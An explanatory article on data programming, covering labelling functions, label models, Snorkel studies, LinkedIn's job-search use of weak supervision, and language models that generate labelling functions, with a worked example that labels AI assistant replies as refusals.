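# Data programming: training data from noisy labelling functions

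## What data programming is and how it began

Data programming is a method of producing training data for machine-learning models. A classifier such as a spam filter usually learns from examples that people have labelled one at a time. In data programming, people instead write small programs that each label some of the examples, sometimes wrongly. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is and combines their labels into one label per example, and a second model then trains on those labels. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the name in *Data Programming* (2016), though most of the method's components are older.

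### What labels cost

Neural networks often need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples to reach their best performance, according to *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the Stanford group's software for data programming. The Stanford AI Lab says that assembling and cleaning such a set often takes person-months or years.

The price of a label depends on how hard the judgement is. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, 5,000 labels from online crowd workers cost $416, or about 8 cents each. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), labelling which features of a product or service a text praises or criticises cost about £0.41 per example for three crowd workers' answers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) covers a subtler task, deciding whether "they" refers to one person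 or several. Its crowd workers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93. People needed one to two hours for each hundred.

Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade AI models. At that rate, a lawyer working at the pace of the pronoun study would cost $40,000 to $80,000 for 10,000 examples.

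Hand labelling may also have to be repeated when the categories change. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a team that has labelled reviews as positive or negative and then decides it needs a neutral category. If the labels were made by hand, someone has to go back through the reviews, but if they came from code, the team can edit the code and run it again.

Language models have since made labelling much cheaper. In the TikTok study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Some models cost more. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* puts the larger GPT-5.2 Pro at roughly $0.36 per example, close to crowd prices. Where labels are nearly free, the difficulty shifts from paying for them to knowing which ones to trust, the problem data programming was originally designed to solve.

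### From functions to a trained model

The basic unit of data programming is the labelling function, a small program that takes an example and either gives it a label or abstains. If X is the set of examples and Y the set of possible labels, a labelling function is a map λ: X → Y ∪ {∅}, where ∅ stands for an abstention. The *Snorkel* paper gives a simple function for finding statements in medical articles that a chemical causes a disease. It looks for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. It returns "true" if the chemical comes first, returns "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is absent. The function runs over a million sentences as easily as over ten, but it will miss statements that use "led to" and will wrongly return "true" for "no evidence that the drug causes asthma".

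A labelling function can be anything that labels some of the examples with some rate of error, and text patterns are only one kind. In *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) also include database lookups, models trained for other tasks, off-the-shelf language tools and individual crowd workers.

Suppose that a team has 10,000 replies from an AI assistant and wants to label each one "refusal" or "not refusal". Nobody has time to read them all, so the team sets up three labelling functions:

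- The phrase list votes "refusal" when a reply contains a stock phrase such as "I can't help with that", and otherwise abstains.
- The length rule votes "refusal" on replies under 20 words and "not refusal" on replies over 150 words, and abstains in between.
- The older classifier, which a colleague once trained on the replies of an earlier assistant, votes for a label when it gives that label a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise abstains.

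Running all three over the replies produces the label matrix, a table of votes with one row per reply and one column per function. Here it has 10,000 rows and three columns, and five of the rows might look like this:

| Reply | Phrase list | Length rule | Older classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Sorry, I can't help with that." | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| 2. A 400-word recipe for lentil soup | abstain | not refusal | not refusal |
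| 3. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | abstain | refusal | not refusal |
| 4. A 300-word story in which a shopkeeper says "I can't help with that" | refusal | not refusal | not refusal |
| 5. A 90-word reply that changes the subject and never answers | abstain | abstain | abstain |

The functions conflict on replies 3 and 4. Reply 5 gets no vote, so the set's coverage, the share of examples on which at least one function votes, is four out of five. Coverage can also be measured for a single function, and the phrase list's is two out of five. A function's accuracy is the share of its votes that are correct, ignoring abstentions. The phrase list is right about reply 1 and wrong about the shopkeeper, so its accuracy is 50%, while the length rule is right three times out of four. The team cannot calculate accuracy for the full 10,000 because it does not have the true labels.

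The first stage is writing the functions, and the second is turning each row of votes into one label. The obvious method is majority vote, which gives each example the label that most voting functions chose. It labels the shopkeeper story correctly, by two votes to one, but leaves the Canberra reply in a tie.

A label model breaks such ties by estimating how reliable each function is and weighting its votes accordingly. It estimates reliability from how the functions agree and disagree across the whole matrix. A function that keeps contradicting the others, on examples where the others agree, gets less weight. Suppose the label model estimates that the length rule is 70% accurate and the older classifier is 90% accurate. If the two err independently, and refusals are as common as other replies, the odds that the Canberra reply is a refusal are (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26 to 1, which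 is a probability of about 0.21. A label that gives a probability for each class is a soft label. Any label that comes from labelling functions, soft or not, is a weak label, whereas a gold label comes from careful human inspection.

A model can learn which labelling functions are accurate without seeing any correct labels, but only by assuming something about how the functions err. If that assumption is false, the weights can be badly off.

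In the third stage, the team trains the end model, the classifier it wanted, on the weak labels. The team needs this stage partly because reply 5 has no soft label. The labelling functions also check only a few phrases and a word count, whereas the end model uses the whole text. It can learn from other wording that tends to accompany refusals, so it has a chance of classifying reply 5 and next month's replies correctly. Most systems keep the label model and the end model separate so that any classifier can serve as the end model, although Zhang and colleagues also describe systems that train the two together.

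Training on a soft label splits the penalty between the two possible labels. For the Canberra reply, the end model's penalty is 0.21 times what it would be if the reply were a refusal, plus 0.79 times what it would be if it were not. A doubtful label therefore affects the model less than a confident one. In *Snorkel*, Ratner and colleagues show why this matters with a case in which one accurate source covers few examples and one poor source covers many. Using the accurate source's label wherever it exists, and the poor source's label everywhere else, yields a training set with an expected accuracy of 60.3%, only marginally better than the poor source. A model that treats all these labels alike cannot make use of the difference in their accuracy.

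Data programming still requires some hand labelling. Snorkel's designers assume that the team has a small labelled set to consult while writing functions, and a separate test set with gold labels for evaluating the end model. Both sets can be orders of magnitude smaller than the training set.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers who extract facts from text were using databases to label their training data well before 2016. In molecular biology the practice goes back to the late 1990s. The best-known version comes from Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*. They took 1.8 million pairs of names from Freebase, a large public database of facts. Each pair was linked by one of 102 relations, such as the one between a film and its director. They then searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both names in a pair and treated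 every such sentence as a likely statement of the relation. For comparison, the standard hand-labelled collection of the time held fewer than 17,000 relation instances.

Mintz and colleagues knew that their labels were noisy. If the database lists Richmond as a place in Virginia and Nantes as a place in France, a sentence that calls Richmond the Virginian capital is labelled as stating that one place contains another, but so is a sentence about French Protestants benefiting from the Edict of Nantes. Only the Richmond sentence is useful for training a classifier. They relied on the volume of data to outweigh the bad labels. The trained classifier extracted 10,000 facts with 67.6% of them correct, which is impressive for a system with no hand-labelled sentences but still leaves about one fact in three wrong. In data programming terms, the database was a single labelling function, with nothing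 to check it against.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested crowdsourced labels against expert ones in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to redo five language tasks that experts had already labelled, and collected ten answers per item. In one task, workers rated the emotional content of 100 news headlines on seven scales, for a total cost of $2. Individual workers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, but the average rating from about four workers matched one expert across the seven scales combined. On fear, even ten workers fell short. In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, and the majority disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one. In that case the expert was wrong, having marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

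Snow and colleagues also found that workers range from very accurate to careless, so a plain average wastes information. Dawid and Skene (1979) had already addressed this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Data programming applies the same idea to programs. Ratner and colleagues stress that a crowd has many workers who each label a few items, while data programming has a few functions that each label a large share of the data.

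Data programming most directly replaced the practice of writing rules as one script, a sequence of if-then statements that gave each example the label from the first rule that applied. The weakness of this approach is that the labels depend on the order of the rules. With the assistant replies, a script that runs the phrase list first, then the length rule, then the older classifier labels both the shopkeeper story and the Canberra reply as refusals. It never reaches the classifier, which had both right. Putting the classifier first would fix these two, but an engineer would have to know to do that, and finding a good order by trial and error is slow. Ratner and colleagues, who with their collaborators had built several systems this way, report that tuning a script often took weeks or more.

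### The 2016 comparison with scripts

Ratner and colleagues at Stanford used those scripts as a baseline. They proved a theorem about how the method's error shrinks as unlabelled data grows, and reran three of the text-extraction systems with data programming in place of the script. One system extracted relations between people, organisations and other entities from news articles for TAC-KBP Slot Filling, a 2014 public competition. Another searched scientific papers for genetic mutations that cause particular traits, and the third searched for interactions between genes. The scripts and the label model used the same labelling functions, and the researchers scored both on a hand-labelled test set kept out of development.

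The score was F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model cannot score well by being strong on one and hopeless on the other. On the news task, data programming reached a precision of 50.5% and a recall of 29.2%, for an F1 of 37.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. The end models in these results used features that people had designed by hand:

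| Task | Labelling functions | Examples labelled | F1, script | F1, data programming | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 2.03 million | 35.10 | 37.02 | 1.92 |
| Mutations and traits | 146 | 256,000 | 55.65 | 57.24 | 1.59 |
| Gene interactions | 7 | 129,000 | 57.23 | 60.83 | 3.60 |

Ratner and colleagues report an average gain of 2.34 points (the scores in the table give 2.37). Their result on the news task would have won the 2014 competition. They repeated the test with an LSTM, a neural network that reads text in sequence and learns its own features, and data programming again scored higher on all three tasks, by 0.47 to 4.94 points.

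These gains are modest and reported without margins of error, so the smallest deserve little weight. But all six comparisons show a gain, and the test if anything favoured the scripts, since engineers had spent weeks tuning the rules to work in that form. Because the test only compared two ways of using the same rules, it doesn't show how either would perform against a large hand-labelled training set.

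Much of the gain probably came from the soft labels, which let the end model give more weight to votes from the better functions and less to the rest. The label model had little opportunity to settle conflicts better than a script that applies the functions in a fixed order, because the functions rarely conflicted. On the news task they conflicted on 0.15% of all candidates, or about one in 200 of those that received a label. For gene interactions it was about one in 24. Outside those cases, the two methods will seldom choose different labels.

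### Labels for language models

In all of these tasks a label sorts a single example into a category, but developers of language models also need labels that compare examples. A preference pair is two answers to one query, with a label marking which is better. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to score answers, then use its scores to train the language model. "The first is better" and "the second is better" are two classes, so a labelling function can vote on a preference pair just as it votes on a refusal. Its mistakes can then affect the reward model and, through it, how an assistant answers.

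## Writing labelling functions by hand

Labelling refusals and labelling preference pairs both start with someone writing functions. The team defines each label, reads a small sample of examples, writes functions for the patterns it notices, and runs them over all the data. It then repeatedly checks which examples the functions labelled and where they disagreed, revises the functions, and runs them again.

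### From a definition to code

The team needs to agree on what a label means before writing functions for it. In the assistant example, reply 5 changes the subject and never answers, so the team must decide whether that counts as a refusal. They must also decide how to label a reply that does half of what the user asked and declines the rest. If two people would decide differently, their functions will conflict even when both work as intended, and no label model can recover a definition that the team never agreed on.

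Next the team reads its development sample, the small labelled set it consults while writing functions. To build BoxWRENCH, a set of test tasks for data programming, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025, *Stronger Than You Think*) drew labelled examples at random, 250 for a typical task, and looked for patterns in each class. They then wrote several functions per class using keywords, dictionaries and text patterns. They measured coverage and conflict on the full data, since neither requires true labels, and checked the finished functions' accuracy on a separate labelled set.

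In Python, the three functions for refusals might look like this:

```python
REFUSAL, NOT_REFUSAL, ABSTAIN = 1, 0, -1

STOCK_PHRASES = ["i can't help with that", "i'm unable to assist"]

def phrase_list(reply):
    text = reply.lower()
    if any(phrase in text for phrase in STOCK_PHRASES):
        return REFUSAL
    return ABSTAIN

def length_rule(reply):
    words = len(reply.split())
    if words < 20:
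        return REFUSAL
    if words > 150:
        return NOT_REFUSAL
    return ABSTAIN

def older_classifier(reply):
    p = old_model.refusal_probability(reply)
    if p >= 0.8:
        return REFUSAL
    if p <= 0.2:
        return NOT_REFUSAL
    return ABSTAIN
```

The phrase list misses refusals that are phrased differently ("I'd rather not get into that") or written in other languages. It also misses every reply that spells "can't" with a curly apostrophe, because the list has a straight one. This kind of bug raises no error, and the only symptom may be coverage well below what the team expected.

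The length rule mislabels long refusals as well as short correct answers like the Canberra one. If a model spends 200 words explaining why it won't help and suggesting alternatives, the rule labels the reply "not refusal".

If the new assistant declines requests in a different style from its predecessor, the older classifier can give the wrong label a probability of 95%. The 80% cut-off doesn't remove these errors, because it removes only replies with mid-range probabilities.

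After the first run, the team has to choose which examples to read next. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 people who sorted news articles by topic, using three versions of a labelling tool. People with the simplest version could only browse the articles in order or pick them arbitrarily. Their accuracy rose and then levelled off, and they complained that the tool kept showing them articles their functions already covered. People whose version also picked out uncovered, conflicting and uncertain articles did better. In a separate experiment on restaurant reviews, nine people who wrote Snorkel functions in code also made fast early gains and then slowed down. The groups were small and Li and colleagues were testing their own tool, but it is sensible to look for replies with no votes or conflicting votes, because a team learns more from them than from another "I can't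 help with that" that its functions already label.

### Kinds of function, and when to abstain

Most hand-written functions look for keywords or text patterns. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) calls these surface functions and says they tend to be precise but often cover few examples and transfer poorly to other domains. For example, a list of refusal phrases from one assistant may be nearly useless on another.

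Other functions check a database. To find statements that a chemical causes a disease, Ratner and colleagues used a public database that separates chemicals that cause a disease from chemicals that treat it. One function votes "true" for chemical-disease pairs in the first group, and another votes "false" for pairs in the second. Using two functions lets the label model weight them separately, which matters because parts of one database can differ in accuracy. Snorkel can generate hundreds of such functions from a large database with one line of code.

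A function can also apply a threshold to something it measures, such as the length of a reply or the distance between two names in a sentence. It can call an existing model, such as the older classifier, or reproduce one person's labels. In one test, Ratner and colleagues used 505 tweets about the weather, each graded by 20 crowd workers. They treated each of the 102 workers as a labelling function that abstains on every tweet the worker didn't grade.

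Labelling functions can use information that the end model never receives. In another Snorkel project, the functions labelled X-rays using radiologists' written reports, while the end model learned to find abnormalities from the images alone.

Combining different kinds of labelling function helped in the one case where Ratner and colleagues measured it. On the chemical and disease task, text patterns alone gave an end model with an F1 of 42.3. Adding the database look-ups raised recall from 42.4% to 54.1% but cut precision from 42.3% to 37.5%, which raised F1 by 2 points. Adding functions that used a statement's position in the document, or its relation to other candidates, raised F1 by 1 more point.

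The absence of a stock phrase is only weak evidence that a reply is not a refusal, so the phrase list should abstain when it finds none. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 replies are refusals and that the list catches 500 of them without a false alarm. If it voted "not refusal" on everything else, it would be 95% accurate, but it would vote wrongly on all 500 of the refusals that the other functions are there to catch. Thresholds need a gap in the middle for the same reason, so the length rule abstains on replies of 20 to 150 words.

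The team still needs functions that vote "not refusal". These functions should look for signs of an answer, such as a block of code or a numbered list of steps, rather than rely on the absence of signs of a refusal.

How good does a function have to be? Snorkel AI, the company that grew out of the Stanford project, set a low bar. If a rule can label some subset of the data with better-than-random precision, Snorkel AI's *Applied AI* recommends, "toss it in". Snorkel AI's *creating good labeling functions* adds that having more functions, and more varied ones, generally improves the final model. This is reasonable advice if the label model estimates reliability well, because a poor function then gets little weight. Under majority vote it is riskier: wherever the poor function is the only one to vote, its label goes into the training set at full strength. Variety also matters more than number,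 since near-copies of one function repeat its mistakes. (The company itself has moved away from selling this kind of software. Snorkel AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes it as a "frontier AI data lab" and not a self-serve labelling tool.)

### Coverage, overlap and conflict

Overlap is the share of examples with at least two votes, and conflict is the share whose votes disagree. In the earlier table of five replies, every reply with a vote has at least two, so overlap equals coverage, at 80%. The functions disagree about the Canberra reply and the shopkeeper story, so conflict is 40%.

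Real sets of labelling functions rarely produce so many votes per example. Ratner and colleagues reported these figures in 2016 for the three text-extraction systems described earlier and for a fourth task, finding mentions of diseases. The last column is calculated from their numbers.

| Task | Functions | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict | Labelled examples with two or more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
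| News | 40 | 29.39% | 1.38% | 0.15% | 4.7% |
| Mutations and traits | 146 | 53.61% | 26.71% | 2.05% | 49.8% |
| Gene interactions | 7 | 7.70% | 0.35% | 0.32% | 4.5% |
| Disease mentions | 12 | 53.32% | 31.81% | 0.98% | 59.7% |

Low overlap is a problem for any method that learns from agreement. If only one function votes on an example, there is no other vote to compare it with, so the example can't help show how accurate that function is. On the news task, more than 95% of the labelled examples have only one vote. About 95,000 have more, but 40 functions make 780 pairs, so an average pair shares roughly 120 examples. Those examples may not be typical, because functions tend to overlap on the obvious cases, and a function that does well there may do badly where it votes alone.

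Low overlap also limits how much good weights can help. When an example has only one vote, the label follows that vote whatever its weight, provided the function is better than chance, and the weight affects only the confidence of the soft label. Ratner and colleagues bounded the gain from weighting in a simple case where functions vote independently and equally often, and each is right more often than wrong. If examples get d votes on average and the functions' average accuracy is a, even perfect weights can beat majority vote by at most d² × a × (1 − a). With 0.1 votes per example and 75% accuracy, that is 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.2 percentage points.

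The gene interaction row is odd in a different way. Its conflict rate is low only because its functions rarely overlap. When two or more of them vote on the same example, they disagree about nine times in ten. If only two vote and they disagree, one must be wrong, but there is no way to tell which from the votes alone, so it would help the team to read some of those examples.

Snorkel also reports these figures for each function separately, and can add each function's accuracy if labels are available. In an example from *Snorkel guide*, an online tutorial on spam, a function called "check out" votes on 22% of comments and one called "check" on 30%. Every vote by "check out" overlaps with another function's, as expected if "check" looks for the shorter string. "Check out" is right 22 times out of 22, but a function with a true accuracy of 87% would manage that about one time in 20.

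### The Snorkel user study

An early hackathon suggested that subject experts without machine learning expertise can write good labelling functions quickly. In under eight hours, a handful of bioinformatics researchers built a training set for tagging disease names, and Ratner and colleagues report that the resulting model came within 10 F1 points of one trained on hand labels.

They then ran a formal study, inviting 15 researchers from 33 applications to a two-day workshop. The researchers' backgrounds included bioinformatics, clinical informatics and data mining. All could program in Python, but 40% had little or no experience of machine learning. Their task was to find sentences in news articles stating that two people are married. The participants spent 2.5 hours of the seven-hour first day writing functions. One declined to write any functions, which left 14 scores.

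For comparison, Ratner and colleagues trained models on 2,500 crowd labels each, about as many as one person can produce in seven hours at ten seconds a label. These models had a mean F1 of 20.9. The participants' models averaged 30.4, 45.5% higher, with scores ranging from 12.0 to 48.7. Eight of the 14 matched or beat the models trained on crowd labels.

The claim that experts build models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel also comes from this study. It compares seven hours of hand labelling with 2.5 hours of using Snorkel. This leaves out the rest of the first day, which participants spent learning the method, so the figure is a fair estimate for a second project but not for a first. The performance result doesn't have this problem, because the hand labelling took up the whole seven hours.

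The comparison has other weaknesses. It ignores the time it took to label the participants' development set. In the Stanford group's own experiments on this task, the development set had 2,796 examples. If the workshop used the same set, participants could consult more hand labels than the 2,500 used to train the rival models. Those 2,500 examples were also a random sample, and only about 8% of examples in this task are positive, so they would have included roughly 200 marriages. Someone labelling by hand could have searched for more. The comparison also covers only one task and 14 participants, who had all applied to learn the tool.

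The study is more convincing on what separates good functions from bad ones. Participants wrote a median of ten functions, typically two lines long, and on average 58% of them were text patterns. The lowest-scoring participants had too few votes for the negative label, since words that suggest a marriage come to mind more easily than signs that two people in a sentence are not married. The highest scorers wrote one or two negative functions with high coverage, plus several fairly accurate positive ones. Experience also seems to help. The Stanford group's own 11 functions reached an F1 of 54.2, mainly because their patterns were more accurate.

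### Rewriting the ChemProt functions

Small repairs can improve labelling functions. ChemProt is a collection of scientific abstracts used to classify the relation between a chemical and a protein as one of ten types. Researchers had tested label models for years on the same set of keyword functions for this task. Zhang and colleagues revisited those functions, using a sample of 250 examples and advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience.

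Some faults were basic. A function that looked for "not" also matched "notable", so they added spaces around the keyword. They deleted a function that looked for "induce" because the word is too general to indicate one relation. They also changed seven functions to account for where the chemical and protein appear in the text, since a keyword far from both names probably describes something else.

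On the test set, the precision of the combined labels (the share that are correct, leaving out examples with no label) rose from 0.55 to 0.63, while coverage fell from 0.86 to 0.81. The gain in precision outweighed the loss of coverage, since correct labels rose from about 48% of all examples to 51% and wrong ones fell from 39% to 30%. The end model also improved, and ordinary training needed about twice as many hand labels as before to match its F1.

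This trade can harm the end model if the lost examples are all of one kind. Suppose the refusal team tightens its functions until they label only stock phrases as refusals. Precision will be excellent, but the training set will contain no unusual refusals for the end model to learn from.

The other danger is writing rules that fit only the development sample. Suppose a keyword appears in five of the 250 examples but predicts the label no better than a coin toss. It will still label all five correctly one time in 32. A team that tries 100 such keywords can expect to find about three that get all five right, and it will keep them.

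Smaller development samples are worse because they contain fewer examples of rare classes. For a BoxWRENCH task on unfair terms in online contracts, the sample had 24 examples, and more than 90% of the data belongs to a single class. That leaves perhaps two examples for the other eight classes together, so the law graduate student who wrote the functions had to rely mostly on what they already knew.

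The usual protection against overfitting is to score the functions on labelled examples that nobody read while writing them. Ratner and colleagues also had the test sets labelled by people who took no part in writing the functions. Labels from the ChemProt rewrite were 59% correct on the development sample and 63% correct on the test set, whereas overfitting would have made them less accurate on the test set.

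### Job search at LinkedIn

In *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems*, Vasudevan (2025) describes the use of hand-written functions at a much larger scale. LinkedIn's job search learns its ranking from user actions such as applying for a job or dismissing it. These actions don't reliably show relevance, because some people apply for nearly everything and others dismiss jobs when they have finished looking at them. LinkedIn wanted to rank plainly irrelevant results lower.

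The team wrote ten functions that return true, false or null (an abstention). One checks whether a job title in the query also appears in the job's title. Another uses an existing model to check whether the user and the job are at most one seniority level apart. A third looks up whether the title and the job belong to the same industry.

LinkedIn weighted the votes using hand-labelled data rather than agreement between the functions. Its in-house annotators labelled 4,500 search results as "extremely irrelevant" or not, and the team used these labels to measure how often each function gives each answer in the two groups. The weight of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between those two rates. A null answer, meaning the function abstains, also gets a weight, so it can count as evidence. On the 20% of results held back for testing, the combined score had an AUC of 0.86, meaning that a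 randomly chosen extremely irrelevant result scores higher than a randomly chosen result from the other group 86% of the time.

The system then adjusted hundreds of millions of training examples. If the functions give a job a probability p of being irrelevant, its new label is (1 − p) times the old one plus p times a low value. For example, if an application counts as 1 and the low value is 0.1, the same as for a dismissal, then an application to a job with p = 0.8 counts as 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28.

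The choice of low value mattered a great deal. Using the value of a dismissal made results more relevant but reduced revenue. Using zero improved relevance further, but users applied for fewer jobs and dismissed more. The version that met LinkedIn's goal used the dismissal value and left advertised jobs alone. It cut mismatches between query and job by 9% to 15%, although LinkedIn counted these with rules much like the labelling functions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. People's responses are better evidence. Positive ratings from recruiters rose by 11% and job-search sessions by 0.8%, though Vasudevan gives no margin of error for either.

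## Having a language model write the functions or cast the votes

Participants in the Snorkel study each wrote about ten functions in 2.5 hours. A language model can write that many in minutes, and the resulting code labels every example without calling the model again. The model can also cast the votes itself by answering a question about each example, such as "Does this reply decline the user's request?" A labelling function that uses a language model's answer as its vote is called a prompted labelling function.

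### Code written once or a question for every example

Prompted functions can cost much more than generated code, because a team pays for each answer instead of each program. In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) put the cost of labelling 7,569 medical documents with GPT-4 at over $1,200, compared with $0.70 for having GPT-4 write ten programs. Prices have since fallen, so the difference matters less. At the TikTok study's price of a tenth of a cent per comment, asking ten questions about each of 10,000 assistant replies would cost about $100.

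People can read generated code before they use it. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ScriptoriumWS*, asked OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, for a function that finds spam among YouTube comments. One result returns "spam" for any comment containing "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and "not spam" for everything else. A reader can see that it will label "I like this song" as spam, and that it never abstains, although the prompt said the function should abstain when unsure. With a prompted function, people can read only the question. The model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not give the real reason.

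A saved program gives the same text the same label every time, whereas a prompted function's votes can change when the vendor updates the model or someone rewords the question. Having a language model write the programs is much less repeatable than running them. Guan, Chen and Koudas (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?*, generated functions five times for a task that sorts computer science abstracts into two fields. The end models had a mean F1 of 57, with a standard deviation of 19 points. A team should therefore save the functions as well as the prompt.

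Prompted functions can test for things that are hard to express in code. No phrase list will catch reply 5, which changes the subject instead of answering, but a model can answer "Does this reply avoid the question?" *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* describes a Yelp review complaining that a business displays opening hours but no longer admits the public. Programs from two earlier systems all abstained on it because it contains no word like "terrible" or "rude".

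The ALCHEmist results show the same limit. On Yelp reviews, end models trained on labels from GPT-3.5's programs were 57.5% accurate, against 84.5% when GPT-3.5 labelled each review itself. On the medical documents, where the task was to tell three types of cancer apart, the programs did better, with 96.8% against 71.6%, probably because the texts name the organ. Huang and colleagues report that programs improved on direct labelling by 12.9% on average, but their scores show that this average covers only the five tasks out of eight where the programs did better. The average over all eight is 2.7%.

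Labelling functions for images are even harder to generate. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a program to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, it wrote one that compares the amounts of green and blue, which identifies the background rather than the bird. They instead asked a model which features matter, such as the type of foot, and had a separate image model score each photograph for those features. The generated program then only has to compare the scores.

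### From a prompt to a set of functions

For the refusal task, a prompt might look like this:

```python
# Write a Python function that labels replies from an AI assistant.
# A refusal declines the request or avoids answering it.
# Return 1 for a refusal, 0 for any other reply, and -1 if unsure.

def label_reply(reply):
```

A basic prompt for writing a labelling function states the task, defines the labels, and specifies the function's name and input. In the ScriptoriumWS tests, Huang and colleagues tried adding background on the task, rules of thumb from human-written functions, complete human-written functions, or labelled examples to the prompt. None of these helped consistently. Labelled examples raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 73% to 84% on YouTube comments, but lowered it from 51% to 45% on news topics.

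DataSculpt, Guan and colleagues' system, gives the model less freedom. It shows the model one unlabelled example at a time and asks for a label and the words that justify it. If the model labels a film review negative because of the word "horrible", DataSculpt creates a function that votes "negative" on every review containing "horrible". For tasks about how two things are related, the model supplies text patterns such as "A-induced B". The model writes very little code, so little can crash. DALL, from Li and colleagues, is similar. The model fills in a structured form, DALL converts the form into code, and a person decides whether to use the result.

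DataSculpt gave its language model 50 examples per task. Choosing them at random generally worked better than choosing those with the least certain predictions from the current end model. This is surprising, since people using DALL did better when the tool selected uncertain articles for them. The likely reason is that a language model often mislabels a hard example and then writes a function that matches the wrong label. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the language model's labels were less accurate for the uncertain examples than for random ones.

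Asking the model for one answer per example yields few functions, so it helps to sample several. Guan and colleagues had the model reason step by step, took ten answers per example and pooled the keywords. On average, this raised the coverage of the set of functions by about 10 percentage points and the end model's score by 3.5 points, though the individual functions became no more accurate.

The next step is to run the candidates and discard the bad ones. DataSculpt applies three filters:

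- The validity filter rejects keywords longer than three words, patterns that don't run, and labels that don't exist.
- The accuracy filter rejects functions that are less than 60% accurate on a hand-labelled validation set.
- The redundancy filter rejects a function if it agrees with an existing one on more than 95% of the examples where either votes.

The accuracy filter clearly helps. Without it, the end model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 79% to 69%. But removing the redundancy filter improved the end model on nine of the 12 tasks, mostly by small amounts. Guan and colleagues suggest that the language model tends to produce its good functions repeatedly, so keeping the repeats gives those functions more weight.

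But the accuracy filter has little data to use when functions rarely vote. The validation set for YouTube comments has 120 examples, and the average generated function votes on two or three of them. A function that votes on none passes automatically. The filter also requires hand labels, and the validation set for news topics has 12,000 of them, so people still have to label data even though they don't write the functions.

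### Generated functions against human-written ones

WRENCH is a standard collection of test tasks that comes with human-written labelling functions. Huang and colleagues used Codex to generate functions for six of its tasks, and Guan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for ten. Both groups compared their generated functions with the human-written ones. The table gives the average coverage and accuracy of individual functions on the five tasks for which both groups report them. The Codex figures are for the basic prompt.

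| Task | Human: coverage / accuracy | Codex: coverage / accuracy | GPT-3.5: coverage / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 17% / 83% | 59% / 65% | 2.5% / 74% |
| Text-message spam | 0.7% / 97% | 82% / 90% | 0.7% / 91% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 24% / 70% | 89% / 60% | 3.8% / 72% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% / 73% | 72% / 74% | 2.4% / 77% |
| News topics (AG News) | 10% / 82% | 31% / 57% | 0.2% / 85% |

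Much of the difference between the two models probably comes from the form of the functions. Codex wrote whole programs. A program that ends by labelling every remaining example, as the spam function does, has high coverage but makes many errors. Each GPT-3.5 function looks for a single keyword, so it votes rarely but is often right.

High coverage can also make a poor function look good. On the sixth Codex task, the marriage task from the Snorkel study, the average generated function votes on every sentence and is right 81% of the time. Only about 8% of the examples are positive, so a function that always voted "not married" would be right about 92% of the time.

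Huang and colleagues conclude that Codex's functions are about as accurate as human ones and cover far more examples. Coverage of text messages did rise, from 40.5% to 100%, but the claim about accuracy is weaker. With the basic prompt, the combined labels from Codex's functions were 60% accurate on film reviews and 51% on news topics, against 71% and 63% for the human functions. Even this comparison seems to favour Codex, because it appears to count examples that get no label as guesses. The human functions cover only 69% of the news articles, and Guan and colleagues found that the combined labels from those functions were 82% correct on the articles they do cover.

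A better test is whether the generated labels improve an end model. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the human functions' labels and used Codex's only where the human functions gave none. With the basic prompt, the end model improved on three tasks and got worse on the other three. The improvement on text-message spam is doubtful because it is an average over five label models, one of which had an F1 of only 0.06 with the human functions alone. Over the other four, the average F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

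GPT-3.5's functions produced a better end model than the human ones on four of ten tasks, all of which need only general knowledge: YouTube spam, film reviews, Yelp reviews and marriages. They did worst relative to the human functions in biomedicine. On identifying statements that a chemical causes a disease, they gave an F1 of 16, against 55 for the human functions. On ChemProt, they gave 27% accuracy against 54%, even though the human functions were the faulty versions from before the rewrite. GPT-4, with ten answers per example, reached an F1 of 34 on the first of these tasks and 44% accuracy on ChemProt.

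Like the lowest scorers in the Snorkel study, the models wrote too few functions for the negative label. When asked about chemicals and diseases, they usually supplied nothing to show that a chemical does not cause a disease. DataSculpt works around this on such tasks by giving the negative label to every example that no function covers.

Guan and colleagues also tried three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The largest roughly matched GPT-3.5 on simple tasks. The two smaller ones often invented their own examples and wrote functions for those.

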